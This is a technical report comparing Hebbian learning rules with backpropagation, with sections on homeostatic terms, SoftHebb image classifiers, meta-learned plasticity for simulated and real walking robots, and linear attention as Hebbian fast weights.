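A later paper, *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, objects that models that need fast compensation typically assume plasticity runs all the time, whereas the brain regulates it closely. If cells learn only in short episodes, the average rate of Hebbian change is much lower, and slower compensation might be enough, as it was in the worked example with growth of 0.1% a step. The objection is serious, but an episode that lasts longer than the critical time would still need a fast limit.

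Engineers can choose both speeds, so an artificial network can avoid the paradox. But stronger inputs after release are still a problem, as they are for Oja's rule. In the worked example, doubling the input strength would quadruple the growth to 40% a step. With b = 0.5, the unit's activity would then settle at 1.57 instead of 1.18, even with the same target and rule.

### Networks with and without a homeostatic term

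In three papers from 2026, researchers switched off a homeostatic term but kept other limits on the weights, such as decay or a maximum size. The tests therefore show whether homeostasis improves a network whose weights are already bounded, but not whether it can prevent runaway growth.

The largest effect comes from Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but does well on new ones only much later. Leon trained networks with 1,000 hidden units by gradient descent, not by a Hebbian rule, and added seven mechanisms modelled on the brain. After every small batch of examples, the homeostatic mechanism subtracts a target of 0.12 from the fraction of examples that activated each unit, then adds 0.01 times the result to that unit's threshold. The threshold rises by 0.0038 for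 a unit that responds to half the batch and falls by 0.0012 for a silent unit.

In one task, each input was a list of 40 plus or minus signs, and the answer was the product of the first three. The table gives the average number of passes through the training examples before the network answered every test example correctly, over 20 runs. The "mask", another of the seven mechanisms, removes 65% of the connections into the hidden units, keeping the largest weights.

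| Mechanisms switched on | Passes to perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven | 18 |
| All except homeostasis | 35 |
| All except the mask | 53 |
| Homeostasis and the mask only | 22 |
| The mask only | 43 |
| Homeostasis only | 69 |
| None | 137 |

Removing homeostasis roughly doubled the time, though the mask had a larger effect. The rule did not hold every unit at its target. In the fifteen fastest configurations, about 71% of the hidden units were silent on every input, and the network relied on a handful of the others.

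The second task had only 200 training examples, each with 40,000 numbers that were mostly noise, and 5% of the training labels were wrong. When all connections were present, no network without homeostasis reached even 90% test accuracy within 5,000 steps, while homeostasis alone was enough for a perfect score. When the mask removed 65% of the connections, homeostasis was no longer necessary, as all twelve configurations without it passed 90% and seven became perfect. Leon notes that most of the other mechanisms made little difference, and that some trials with other optimisers, such as Adam, gave generally worse results.

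Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, tested a network closer to the subject of this report. Their version of VisNet, a layered model of the brain's visual pathway, learns features from unlabelled pictures with Hebbian and other local rules that stay on throughout training. Its homeostatic term tracks a running average of each unit's activation and does nothing while that average is between 0.75 and 1.25. Above this range it lowers the unit's input, and below it raises the input, in proportion to how far the average is outside the range. Zenke and Gerstner recommend a permitted range of this kind.

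Removing the homeostatic term lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, from 80.1% to 79.2%. The team removed eight components one at a time, and this drop was the smallest. They label the result exploratory because 14 runs gave limited statistical power. The largest drop, 5.5 points, came from removing a rule that weakens links between units that respond alike. Homeostasis probably added little because the network also had weight decay, inhibition between units and a form of normalisation that divides each response by the activity around it.

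The third test gave different results in different models. In *A quantum-like benchmark for context-sensitive associative memory with adaptive plasticity*, Goolam Hossen, Gassab and Craddock (2026) built networks of 90 units that learned two patterns, rested, were shown a third pattern, rested again and then received a cue for the first. The score is the total strength of the first pattern during the final stage. Their main model uses mathematics from quantum theory, with complex numbers for activations, but they make no claim about quantum effects in the brain. Two control models used ordinary real numbers and probabilities.

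Their homeostatic rule depends on a unit's weights, not its activity. When the absolute values of those weights add up to more than 2.4, the rule reduces each weight by the same small amount, so unlike scaling it does not preserve the ratios between them. Switching the rule on raised the main model's recall score by 157.6 on average (95% confidence interval 122 to 194). Typical scores ran from about 600 to 1,000. In the real-valued model, the rule lowered the score by 58.75. In the probability model, the effect was exactly zero on every measure, which suggests that the weights never reached the limit and the rule never acted.

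## How well do Hebbian rules train a network compared with backpropagation?

Networks trained with Hebbian rules usually classify small images a few percentage points less accurately than the same networks trained with backpropagation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best-known Hebbian method classifies 26% of the images correctly, compared with 59% for backpropagation. The method that has closed most of that gap adds a signal about errors at the output, but it gets that signal from backpropagation.

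### How a layer learns without labels

A useful layer needs units that respond to different things, but Oja's rule alone gives every unit the same principal component. Most of the recent Hebbian networks solve this with competition. All the units receive the same input, and the rule moves the weights of the units that respond most strongly towards it. The other units' weights stay the same or move away. After many images, different units respond to different patterns, such as edges at different angles. In a hard winner-take-all layer only the most active unit learns, while in a soft one every unit learns in proportion to its share of the response.

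Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, built deep networks with a soft version called SoftHebb. Each unit k first computes its weighted sum u. A function called softmax then turns the sums of all the units into shares that add up to 1:

yₖ = e^(uₖ/τ) / (e^(u₁/τ) + e^(u₂/τ) + …)

The constant τ, the temperature, sets how evenly the shares fall, and a low value gives nearly everything to the strongest unit. The weight from input i to unit k then changes by

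Δwᵢₖ = η yₖ (xᵢ − uₖ wᵢₖ)

This is Oja's rule with the unit's share in place of one of its two activations. Journé and colleagues reverse the sign of the change for every unit except the strongest. Take three units, inputs of 1.0 and 0.5, a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Unit | Weights before | Sum | Share | Weights after | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.805 and 0.593 | 1.102 |
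| B | 0.60 and 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.585 and 0.811 | 0.991 |
| C | 0 and 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.022 and 1.00 | 0.478 |

Unit A is the strongest, so its first weight changes by 0.1 × 0.41 × (1.0 − 1.10 × 0.80) = +0.005, and it now responds slightly more to this input. The formula would add 0.015 to unit B's first weight, but B's update has its sign reversed, so the weight falls by 0.015 and B responds slightly less.

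Reversing the sign also reverses the leak that keeps Oja's rule stable, so if a losing unit has a positive sum and a weight vector longer than 1, that vector tends to grow further. Journé and colleagues use a learning rate that falls to zero as a unit's weight vector approaches length 1. Under that schedule, the units in the table would not change, because their weight vectors already have length 1.

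For pictures, the network is convolutional, meaning that each unit receives only a small patch and the layer applies the same weights at every position. The first layer learns from one pass through the pictures and is then frozen, and the next layer learns from its output. Finally, gradient descent trains a simple classifier on the last layer's activations. Only this step uses labels. Because the model is frozen when its accuracy is measured, the result shows how well a Hebbian rule can build a network but gives little evidence of how a plastic network performs while its weights keep changing.

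### Accuracy since 2022

Researchers mostly compare these methods on CIFAR-10. Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept SoftHebb's three-layer design but let only the strongest unit learn, and added the BCM rule and inhibition between neighbouring positions. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Hebbian Principle*, turned Oja's rule into an error measure that each block of layers lowers using only gradients from within the block. Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, assigned every unit to a class and used labels throughout. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, reran SoftHebb on larger datasets to compare it with their own method.

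| Pictures | Source | Weights | Labels for features | Hebbian | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Journé and colleagues | 5.9 million | No | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nimmo and Mondragón | 5.9 million | No | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deng and colleagues | About 13 million | No | 81.1% | No figure |
| CIFAR-10 | Fatan Serj and colleagues | 1.2 million | No | 80.1% | 85.8% (another network of equal size) |
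| CIFAR-10 | Loverich | 55.7 million | Yes | 80.7% | No figure |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Fatan Serj and colleagues | 1.2 million | No | 47.6% | 55.1% (another network of equal size) |
| ImageNet | SoftHebb, rerun by Hua and colleagues | No figure | No | 26.1% | 58.8% |

The accuracy of Hebbian rules on CIFAR-10 has barely changed since 2022. The best results are well below what backpropagation achieves when network size and training method are unrestricted. Fatan Serj and colleagues give a figure of 93% to 95% for a standard 18-layer network trained with backpropagation on randomly cropped and flipped images.

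The tie that Nimmo and Mondragón report is weaker evidence than it appears, because they trained the backpropagation network for only 20 passes. It ended at 76.9%, while Journé and colleagues got 84.0% and Hua and colleagues got 87.0% from backpropagation on what appears to be the same three-layer design. SoftHebb beat backpropagation in the 20-pass test, with 79.5%, which suggests that the backpropagation network needed more training. Nimmo and Mondragón themselves say that longer training and more layers favour backpropagation.

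Hebbian features have an advantage when labels are scarce. On STL-10, which contains larger pictures, few of them labelled, SoftHebb reached 76.2% accuracy, while the same network trained with backpropagation on only the labelled pictures reached 74.5%. When Journé and colleagues then adjusted SoftHebb's features with backpropagation, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

A network's design also accounts for much of its score. Journé and colleagues tested a network with a single convolutional layer on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.9% with random, untrained weights, 62.7% with hard winner-take-all learning, 71.1% with SoftHebb and 72.4% with backpropagation. Fatan Serj and colleagues' full design scored 61.4% before any learning. Hebbian learning therefore improves on an untrained network, but by much less than the headline figures suggest, and a poorly chosen rule can do worse than no learning.

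All these networks classify pictures. Hua and colleagues leave transformers, the design behind language models, to future work, so none of these results shows how well a Hebbian rule could train a language model.

### Why the gap widens

In the tests by Hua and colleagues, SoftHebb trailed backpropagation by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10, 7.6 on CIFAR-100 and 32.8 on ImageNet. The most likely reason is that a Hebbian layer gets no information about what later layers need. It learns the same features whether the task is to tell cats from dogs or red cars from blue ones. If it drops a detail, no later layer can recover it. When Deng and colleagues rebuilt pictures from SoftHebb's features, the colours tended to be missing, which would hurt any task that depends on them.

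Hebbian rules also favour patterns that are common and strong over patterns that are useful. Suppose horizontal edges appear in one patch in ten, and the whiskers that distinguish two kinds of animal appear in one patch in 10,000. If both drive the units equally, the edges cause 1,000 times as many updates. Gradient descent partly avoids this problem, because edges produce little error once the network uses them well, and most of the change then comes from pictures the network still gets wrong. Common patterns may be enough to separate ten very different classes, but many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differ only in details.

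Competition helps by making units different from one another. When Nimmo and Mondragón removed it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.8% to 19.9% (random guessing gives 10%). But the differences that competition creates aren't necessarily the ones that matter for the task.

Adding layers to a network trained with Hebbian rules does not reliably improve its accuracy, although more layers should let it combine simple features into complex ones. Journé and colleagues found that adding a second layer to a network without convolution lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.9% to 32.9%. Adding convolutional layers did raise accuracy, but only when later layers were much wider. Each layer in their networks has four times as many units as the one before, and a layer with four times the inputs and four times the units has 16 times the weights. The third layer holds most of the network's 5.9 million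 weights, and a fourth built the same way would need about 85 million. Deng and colleagues also found smaller gains as they added layers, and suspect that noise builds up because a purely local rule cannot distinguish it from useful information.

### Adding a signal from the output

If missing information about the task causes the gap, supplying some of it should help. Hua and colleagues tested this by using backpropagation only to determine whether each weight should increase or decrease, and a SoftHebb-like rule to determine by how much.

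On ImageNet this raised the SoftHebb network's accuracy from 26.1% to 53.7%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary backpropagation. On ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, the combined rule reached 73.1% and backpropagation 76.0%. These results support the view that the Hebbian rule lacked the right direction of change. But the method needs the full backward calculation, which local rules avoid, and the Hebbian part no longer determines whether a connection strengthens or weakens.

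The Hebbian step size did contribute to accuracy. When the team instead moved every weight by a fixed amount in backpropagation's direction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.4% to 81.0% in the SoftHebb design, and from 86.7% to 63.2% in a 20-layer network. The fixed-step version was a weak baseline, though, because it lacked the usual aids for such methods, including momentum, which averages recent changes. Ordinary backpropagation still beat the combined rule on all five ImageNet networks, by 2.9 to 5.9 points.

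Loverich uses a much cruder signal and no gradients. Each picture passes through the network once. A class's score is the average squared activation of its units in each layer, summed over the layers. If the correct class leads by a sufficient margin, nothing changes. Otherwise the units of the correct class make a Hebbian change, the units of the highest-scoring wrong class make the opposite change, and all other units keep their weights. This trains every layer together and needs no separate classifier. However, the network has more than nine times as many weights as SoftHebb's and scores about the same on CIFAR-10. Loverich had also used the same test pictures in earlier experiments, which may make the reported accuracy slightly too high.

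Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, is a harder test. Deng and colleagues learned features without labels and reached 40.3% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for SoftHebb on their network design. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) reports 42.3% for a local Hebbian rule that adds a pass from the output back towards the input. The two newer methods use different network designs, so the two-point difference is weak evidence that the second method is better. Researchers can also train the learning rule's parameters beforehand, so that its later updates help with a task.

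### What Hebbian rules offer in return

Backpropagation must store each layer's activations until the backward calculation reaches that layer. Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describes a related problem called update locking, in which a layer cannot change its weights until the layers after it have computed their error signals. A SoftHebb layer can update as soon as it has computed its own output, and can then discard the activations. Methods with a global signal lose some of this advantage. Loverich's method, for example, stores every layer's activations until the class scores are ready.

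Hebbian learning can also be fast. Journé and colleagues trained all their features in a single pass through the data, though the classifier on top needed 50 labelled passes on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet. They credit the speed partly to their learning rate. Other Hebbian networks are slower. Each run by Fatan Serj and colleagues took 300 passes and about 26 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, while Loverich's network took 100 passes and about 47 minutes on a gaming card.

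The argument that Hebbian rules use less energy depends on neuromorphic chips, which store weights in the same components that compute with them. Journé and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the copied weights backpropagation needs would require extra circuitry and energy on such chips, but they ran their own networks on an ordinary graphics processor. *Toward all-optical unsupervised Hebbian learning in deep photonic neuromorphic networks* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which connections in optical hardware changed as it processed a few characters. This shows that such hardware can learn by a Hebbian rule, but not that it can match the accuracies above. Fatan Serj and colleagues list obstacles to running their network on a neuromorphic chip, including its 32-bit arithmetic, simultaneous updates and a memory module that compares all its entries together.

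The Hebbian networks of Inoue and colleagues beat sparse networks trained by backpropagation by retaining less information about the input for the same amount of useful information. However, shallow backpropagation networks did about as well when they also had no negative weights, so this restriction may explain part of the benefit. The team also warns that the measure does not directly reflect energy use.

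Claims of robustness have the least support. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a picture so that a network misclassifies it. *SoftHebb* (2021), which introduced the rule for a single layer, reports advantages over backpropagation in shallow networks and finds that the attacks that most confuse the network also confuse the human eye. Journé and colleagues summarise the same work as showing greater resistance to noise and attacks. But that work used one-layer networks, which scored only 43.9% on CIFAR-10 in Journé and colleagues' later tests, so the finding may not carry over to deeper and more accurate ones. Nimmo and Mondragón used only clean pictures and left attacks to future work. When Deng and colleagues added noise to the pictures, the error in rebuilding the clean originals from the features rose only from 0.00337 to 0.00359. That is encouraging, but random noise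 is a much easier test than an adversarial attack.

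## How can a network be trained so that its weights go on changing usefully?

A Hebbian rule changes connections without measuring whether the changes help. Researchers therefore choose the rule by its results. They let a rule change a network's weights during a trial run, score the network's behaviour, adjust the rule and repeat, often for thousands of runs. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. It has an inner loop, in which the rule changes the weights during one run or "lifetime", and an outer loop, in which a search method changes the rule between lifetimes. Developers can stop the outer loop at release, but the inner loop continues while the network is in use.

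### Gradient descent in the outer loop

The search method can be ordinary gradient descent. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, split every connection into a fixed part and a part that changes during the lifetime:

total weight = w + α H

H is the Hebbian trace. It starts each lifetime at zero and then follows the activations:

H(next) = (1 − η) H + η x y

Gradient descent sets a fixed weight w and a plasticity coefficient α for each connection, and one learning rate η for the whole network. None of the three changes during a lifetime. Suppose w is 0.2, α is 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the two activations are 1.0 and 0.4, H rises from 0 to 0.04 and the total weight rises from 0.2 to 0.22. A negative α would make the same activity weaken the connection, and an α of zero would keep its weight fixed.

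Gradient descent works here because the Hebbian update consists only of additions and multiplications. Backpropagation can therefore calculate how a slightly larger α would have changed the error at the end of the lifetime. The factor 1 − η keeps the trace from growing without limit but also makes memories fade when no input arrives. Oja's rule avoids this fading, and Miconi and colleagues used it in some of their tests.

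The method did best on a memory task. A network of 1,001 units received five random patterns of 1,000 plus and minus signs and then had to complete one of them from half its elements. After about 200 training lifetimes it got fewer than 1% of the elements wrong. On an easier version, with two patterns of 50 elements, a plastic network of 51 units learned the task in about 2,000 lifetimes. An LSTM, a standard network that keeps its memories in its activations, needed 2,050 units and about 500,000 lifetimes. The task favours plastic networks, however, since researchers had known for decades that Hebbian networks can store patterns. In a test of recognising new handwritten characters from one example each, the plastic network scored 98.3%, while most rival methods of the time scored between 97.4% and 99.1%.

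*Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (Proroković, 2026) tests whether learned plasticity carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Proroković trained a small network on groups of five related classes, such as five kinds of fish, and tested it on groups that were mostly animals and people. During the test, the main weights stayed fixed and a local rule changed only a fast memory, making larger changes when prediction errors were larger. One pass through 2,500 labelled pictures raised accuracy from 20.0% (chance) to 48.2%. A similar network trained from scratch on each group by backpropagation reached 54.4%. The rule is not purely Hebbian because it needs the correct answer for every picture, and a network in use often has no such answers.

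### A signal that gates learning

With a fixed learning rate, every coincidence of activity leaves a trace, whether or not it matters. Brains regulate plasticity with chemicals such as dopamine, which neuroscientists call neuromodulators. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, imitated them by giving the network an extra output, M, which replaces the learning rate:

H(next) = H + M x y, held between −1 and 1

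With activations of 1.0 and 0.4, an M of 0.5 raises the trace H by 0.2, an M of −0.5 lowers it by 0.2, and an M of zero leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent trains the weights that produce M along with all the others, so the network's own activity determines when its connections change and in which direction. In a second version, each connection keeps a fading record of recent joint activity, and M later converts that record into a change in H. A reward that arrives shortly after a useful action can therefore still strengthen the connections that contributed to the action.

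In one test, a network saw pairs of cues and had to respond according to whether each pair included a target cue. The target was one of four cues, and the network could identify it only from its rewards. Networks with the signal learned the task, while plastic networks without it and networks with fixed weights failed. The gains on language were much smaller. Perplexity, which measures how well a network predicts the next word (lower is better), fell from 104.3 in an ordinary LSTM to 103.8 with plain plasticity and 102.5 with the delayed version of gating. In a larger network, with 24.2 million parameters, gated plasticity lowered it from 62.5 to 61.4. Improvements of under 2% on one collection of text are weak evidence that gating would help much larger networks.

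*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) moved the signal that controls learning into a separate network. This control network receives the main network's last layer of activations and a 1 or a 0 for a right or wrong answer, and it outputs a single number that multiplies every Hebbian change. In one task, eight items had a hidden order, and the main network learned only from neighbouring pairs, such as A before B and B before C. After its weights were frozen, it could also order pairs it had never seen together, such as A and C, so the updates had stored more than a list of pairs. Levine and colleagues report better results than several popular learning models, but the tasks are tiny, with two possible answers and a handful of items.

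*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (Lin and Chen, 2026) analyses a method in which an outer loop evolves the layout of the connections, while Hebb's, Oja's or the BCM rule, multiplied by the current reward, changes the weights. It proves that over T rounds the total shortfall against the best fixed network grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the weights are bounded, that the list of layouts is finite, and that the rule's update points in a direction that reduces the real loss. The last assumption is in doubt for a Hebbian rule, and only experiments can show whether it holds.

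In Lin and Chen's experiments, networks with plastic weights beat evolved networks with fixed weights on three of four simulated control tasks, and every method solved the fourth. PPO and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradient descent to make rewarded actions more likely, did better than the plastic networks on two of the three harder tasks.

### Evolving a rule for each connection

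Most of the work on robots uses a more flexible formula, the ABCD rule:

Δw = η (A x y + B x + C y + D)

A scales the Hebbian product of the two units' activations, B scales the sending unit's activation alone, C scales the receiving unit's, and D adds a constant drift. Usually every connection has its own four coefficients and its own learning rate. With a sending activation of 1.0, a receiving activation of 0.4, and a learning rate of 0.1, setting A to 1 and the rest to zero gives the plain Hebbian change of 0.04. If B is then set to −0.5 and D to 0.05, the change becomes 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.5 + 0.05) = −0.005, and the connection weakens although both units are active.

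The covariance rule expands into the same four kinds of term, so it is a special case of the ABCD rule when the average activations are constant. However, the ABCD rule has no equivalent of Oja's leak, and nothing else in the formula limits the weights.

The coefficients can also store an ordinary fixed network. If A, B and C are zero, each weight drifts in a direction set by its own D, whatever the inputs. If the controller also divides each layer's weights by the largest one, the weights settle into a fixed pattern. They would change at the start of every lifetime, but the network would learn nothing from its surroundings. Coping with conditions that were absent from the outer loop is better evidence of learning than weight changes alone.

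The outer loop is usually an evolution strategy. It makes many copies of the current coefficients, adds random noise to each copy, runs each for a lifetime and then moves the coefficients towards the noise that went with high scores:

h(next) = h + α/(nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here h is the list of coefficients, n the number of copies, σ the size of the noise, α the step size, and εᵢ and Fᵢ the noise and score of copy i. Suppose there are two copies, and the noise on one coefficient is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. If they score 300 and 200, the bracket equals 100 and the coefficient rises. The method needs no gradients and works for anything that can be scored, but each lifetime provides only one number for choosing thousands of coefficients.

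Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used this method to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. Its network had 12,288 connections, so evolution had to find 61,440 numbers, five for each connection. The weights started at random values in every lifetime, and the network received readings of the robot's position and movement but no reward signal. The evolution strategy scored each 1,000-step lifetime by the distance walked, using an intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg. They then tested the best networks on a robot with a damaged left front leg.

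| Robot | Seen in the outer loop | Distance, evolved rules | Distance, evolved fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Damaged right front leg | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Damaged left front leg | No | 452 | 68 |

The plastic network was slower on familiar bodies and much better on the unfamiliar one. It could adapt without a reward because a different body produces different sensor readings, which alter the activations and therefore the weight changes. All the information about success had gone into the rule beforehand, so the network did not try out gaits and keep the ones that worked. The test was fairly mild, as the new injury mirrored one from the outer loop. Results on the unfamiliar body also varied widely between networks.

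Najarro and Risi froze the weights at different moments to find out how quickly they became useful. Between 30 and 80 steps were enough for good walking. When they set a third of the weights to zero during a run, the network rebuilt them within about 10 steps. In a second task, driving a simulated racing car from camera images, evolved rules scored 872 and evolved fixed weights scored 711. A version of the rule with only the A term could not solve this task, which suggests that the other terms matter.

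Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks...*, applied the approach to real robots. They evolved ABCD rules in simulation for a six-legged robot with 18 joints, and divided each layer's weights by the largest one after every update. In simulation, a network with fixed weights and an LSTM performed about as well as the plastic network. On the real robot, the plastic network walked at up to 7 centimetres a second, while the fixed-weight network and the LSTM barely moved in 20 seconds. A second robot, with four legs and 16 joints, walked at about 12 centimetres a second on a flat floor, 6 on uneven blocks and 4 with both front legs locked.

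This is the strongest evidence that plastic weights can help outside a simulator. But the usual way to prepare a fixed network for the real world is to vary friction, mass and terrain during training, and Leung and colleagues did not do this. Their comparison therefore shows that plasticity can replace this variation on these robots, but not whether it works better.

### Weights that oscillate and weights that settle

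Leung and colleagues also found that the weights followed a repeating cycle while the robot walked. Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, examined what such cycles do and how to control them. They evolved ABCD rules for several simulated bodies, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner rewarded mainly for speed. The total reward in one run is called the return. Their main networks had one hidden layer of 16 units.

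They varied three features of the inner loop: normalisation by the largest weight, how often the weights were updated (every fourth step instead of every step), and the activations given to the rule (the average over the last 10 steps instead of the current ones).

| Network on HalfCheetah | Average return |
|---|---|
| Hebbian, no normalisation | 3,370 |
| Hebbian, normalised | 6,385 |
| Hebbian, normalised, slower updates | 5,056 |
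| Hebbian, normalised, averaged activations | 7,240 |
| Hebbian, normalised, slower updates and averaged activations | 7,394 |
| Evolved fixed weights, equal number of evolved values | 3,497 |
| Evolved recurrent network | 4,455 |
| PPO, 16 hidden units | 3,723 |
| PPO, two hidden layers of 64 units | 9,645 |

Normalisation nearly doubled the return. Averaging accounts for most of the remaining gain, because slower updates alone made the result worse, and the difference between the two best Hebbian versions is within the margin of error. Dittrich and colleagues also tried Oja's rule, which kept the weights bounded, but the weights still drifted and the return was lower.

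The best Hebbian network had about twice the return of a PPO network with the same number of hidden units, but the larger PPO network had about 30% more than the best Hebbian one. Dittrich and colleagues treat the PPO figures as reference points because the training methods differ so much. The ranking also depends on the robot. On Walker2d, another two-legged robot, the larger PPO network scored 7,948 and the best Hebbian one 4,549. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, evolved fixed weights did slightly better than any Hebbian network. On Swimmer, the Hebbian networks scored about 364 and PPO about 135.

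With an update at every step and no averaging, the weights swung back and forth throughout the run at about 4 and 8 times a second, the same frequencies as the leg movements. With slower, averaged updates, the weights jumped at the start and then hardly moved. Both patterns are attractors, which are states or cycles of states that a changing system settles into. An attractor makes a plastic network more predictable, though a tester still has to find out which attractor the network will reach.

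Dittrich and colleagues then varied both settings over a wider range. The table shows the share of HalfCheetah runs in which the weights settled.

| Steps averaged | 1 update a second | 5 a second | 10 a second | 20 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 99.9% | 64.4% | 21.9% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 81.7% | 55.0% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94.4% | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

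For these percentages, a run counts as settled if its average weight change after the first 5% of the run is less than 90% of the average during that first 5%, so some "settled" weights may still have been changing a good deal. Each figure covers 1,440 runs from only 16 separate evolutions. Very slow updates also lowered the return, unless the rule averaged over at least four steps.

Averaging probably helps because the legs repeat their movement about four times a second. An average over 20 steps, which last one second, covers several complete cycles and so barely changes. The rule then makes almost the same change at every update, and normalisation turns these repeated changes into a fixed pattern of weights. With the BCM rule's sliding threshold, averaging over too long a time makes a unit unstable, because it delays the correction that limits growth. Here only the Hebbian signal is averaged,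 so normalisation still acts at once.

To test whether running depended on the weight changes, Dittrich and colleagues stopped the updates in the middle of a run. In the network whose weights oscillated, the reward dropped sharply and the runner could no longer move properly. In the network whose weights had settled, the reward hardly changed. The oscillating weights evidently supplied part of the rhythm that drove the legs. Dittrich and colleagues conclude that evolution had tuned the weights and movement as a single system and had not found a way of learning. Anyone who wants to switch updates off as a safeguard would therefore need to know whether their network depends on them. Oscillation alone does not show this, because the weights of Najarro and Risi's robot also followed a looping path, and it could walk with frozen weights.

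After the network had settled, the runner hit a hanging 50-kilogram pendulum. The reward fell and then recovered, and the weights changed briefly before returning to almost the same values. This shows that the attractor is stable, but plasticity may not have caused the recovery, since the same network also ran well with its updates switched off.

The two regimes were harder to control on more difficult tasks. Dittrich and colleagues trained 60 networks for a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, half with each kind of update. With fast updates, 22 of 30 learned to walk steadily, and the weights of all 22 oscillated. With slow, averaged updates, 25 of 30 learned to walk steadily, but the weights settled in only 9 of them. On another four-legged robot, with one shortened leg, the weights of every network oscillated with both kinds of update. On that robot, PPO did better on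 the injuries included in training, while the plastic networks did better on new ones. Najarro and Risi had found the same pattern when comparing plastic networks with fixed-weight ones. Slow, averaged updates therefore make the weights more likely to settle, but do not guarantee it.

### The length of a lifetime

The lifetimes in these experiments are short. A HalfCheetah run lasts 50 seconds, and Najarro and Risi's robot walked for 1,000 steps. Each new lifetime begins with random weights or an empty trace. The outer loop therefore selects rules only for what they do within that time, so a rule that would ruin the network after an hour can score as well as one that would not.

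Longer lifetimes take more computation because the outer loop has to run every one of them in full. Dittrich and colleagues used 128 copies, four runs of each and 1,000 rounds of evolution, which makes 512,000 lifetimes. At 50 seconds each, that is about 300 days of simulated running. If each lifetime lasted a day, it would be about 1,400 years. Longer lifetimes are also a problem for gradient descent, because backpropagation has to store the activations from every step. Proroković limits this storage by splitting the calculation into short windows, but training then doesn't account for how a change to the memory affects predictions in later windows.

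The networks are also small. The largest evolved network, for the racing car, had about 93,000 weights, and the largest trained by gradient descent had 24.2 million parameters. Large language models have billions. Except for those with Leung and colleagues' walking robots, all the experiments ran in simulation or on datasets.

Walking is also unusually regular. A gait repeats several times a second, so the weights can follow its rhythm or average it out. Dittrich and colleagues leave open how their networks would behave in less repetitive tasks, such as finding a route or handling objects. A network that answers questions or drives through a city receives far less regular inputs, and its weights might neither settle nor change in a repeating pattern.

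## Do language models already contain Hebbian updates?

The largest plastic network in the experiments above had 24.2 million parameters. Some language models with billions or trillions of weights now work in a similar way. Many of their layers contain a small matrix that changes with every word the model processes, by a Hebbian rule or a corrected version of one. These matrices normally start from zero with each new text, and all other weights stay fixed, so the models still count as frozen.

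### Fast weights

Fast weights are weights that a network rewrites while it processes an input and usually discards afterwards. The weights set by training are called slow weights. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces the idea of fast weights to the early 1980s. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut gave each connection two weights with different learning rates and used their sum. According to the paper, no network before 1991 learned by gradient descent what to write into its fast weights.

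Jürgen Schmidhuber then proposed a system of two networks. For each input, a slow network produces two lists of numbers, and their outer product changes the weights of a fast network. The outer product is a table of each number in the first list multiplied by each number in the second. For example, the outer product of (2, 3) and (1, 4) has the rows (2, 8) and (3, 12). Gradient descent trains only the slow network. In meta-learning terms, this training is the outer loop, the changes to the fast weights are the inner loop, and one input sequence is the lifetime.

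### From attention to a Hebbian write

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention layer multiplies its input by slow weights to get three lists of numbers called the key, the value and the query. The key labels the token, the value holds the content to pass on, and the query determines which earlier keys matter for the current token.

Ordinary attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token. It compares the current query with each key by multiplying them element by element and adding up the products, which gives a single number, k · q. Softmax turns these numbers into shares, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. The memory used and the computation per token both grow with the length of the text.

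Linear attention drops the softmax. The output is then

y = v₁ (k₁ · q) + v₂ (k₂ · q) + …

Since the query appears in every term, the layer can add up everything else in advance and keep only the total, a matrix W:

W(next) = W + v kᵀ, with y = W q

Here v kᵀ is the outer product of the value and the key, so the weight that links element b of the key to element a of the value changes by the product of those two elements. This is the Hebbian formula Δw = η × x × y with a learning rate of 1, where the key is the sending activation and the value is the receiving one. The matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes, and the layer can discard the individual keys and values. Many versions first pass the keys and queries through another function and divide the output by a running total, but the update has the same form.

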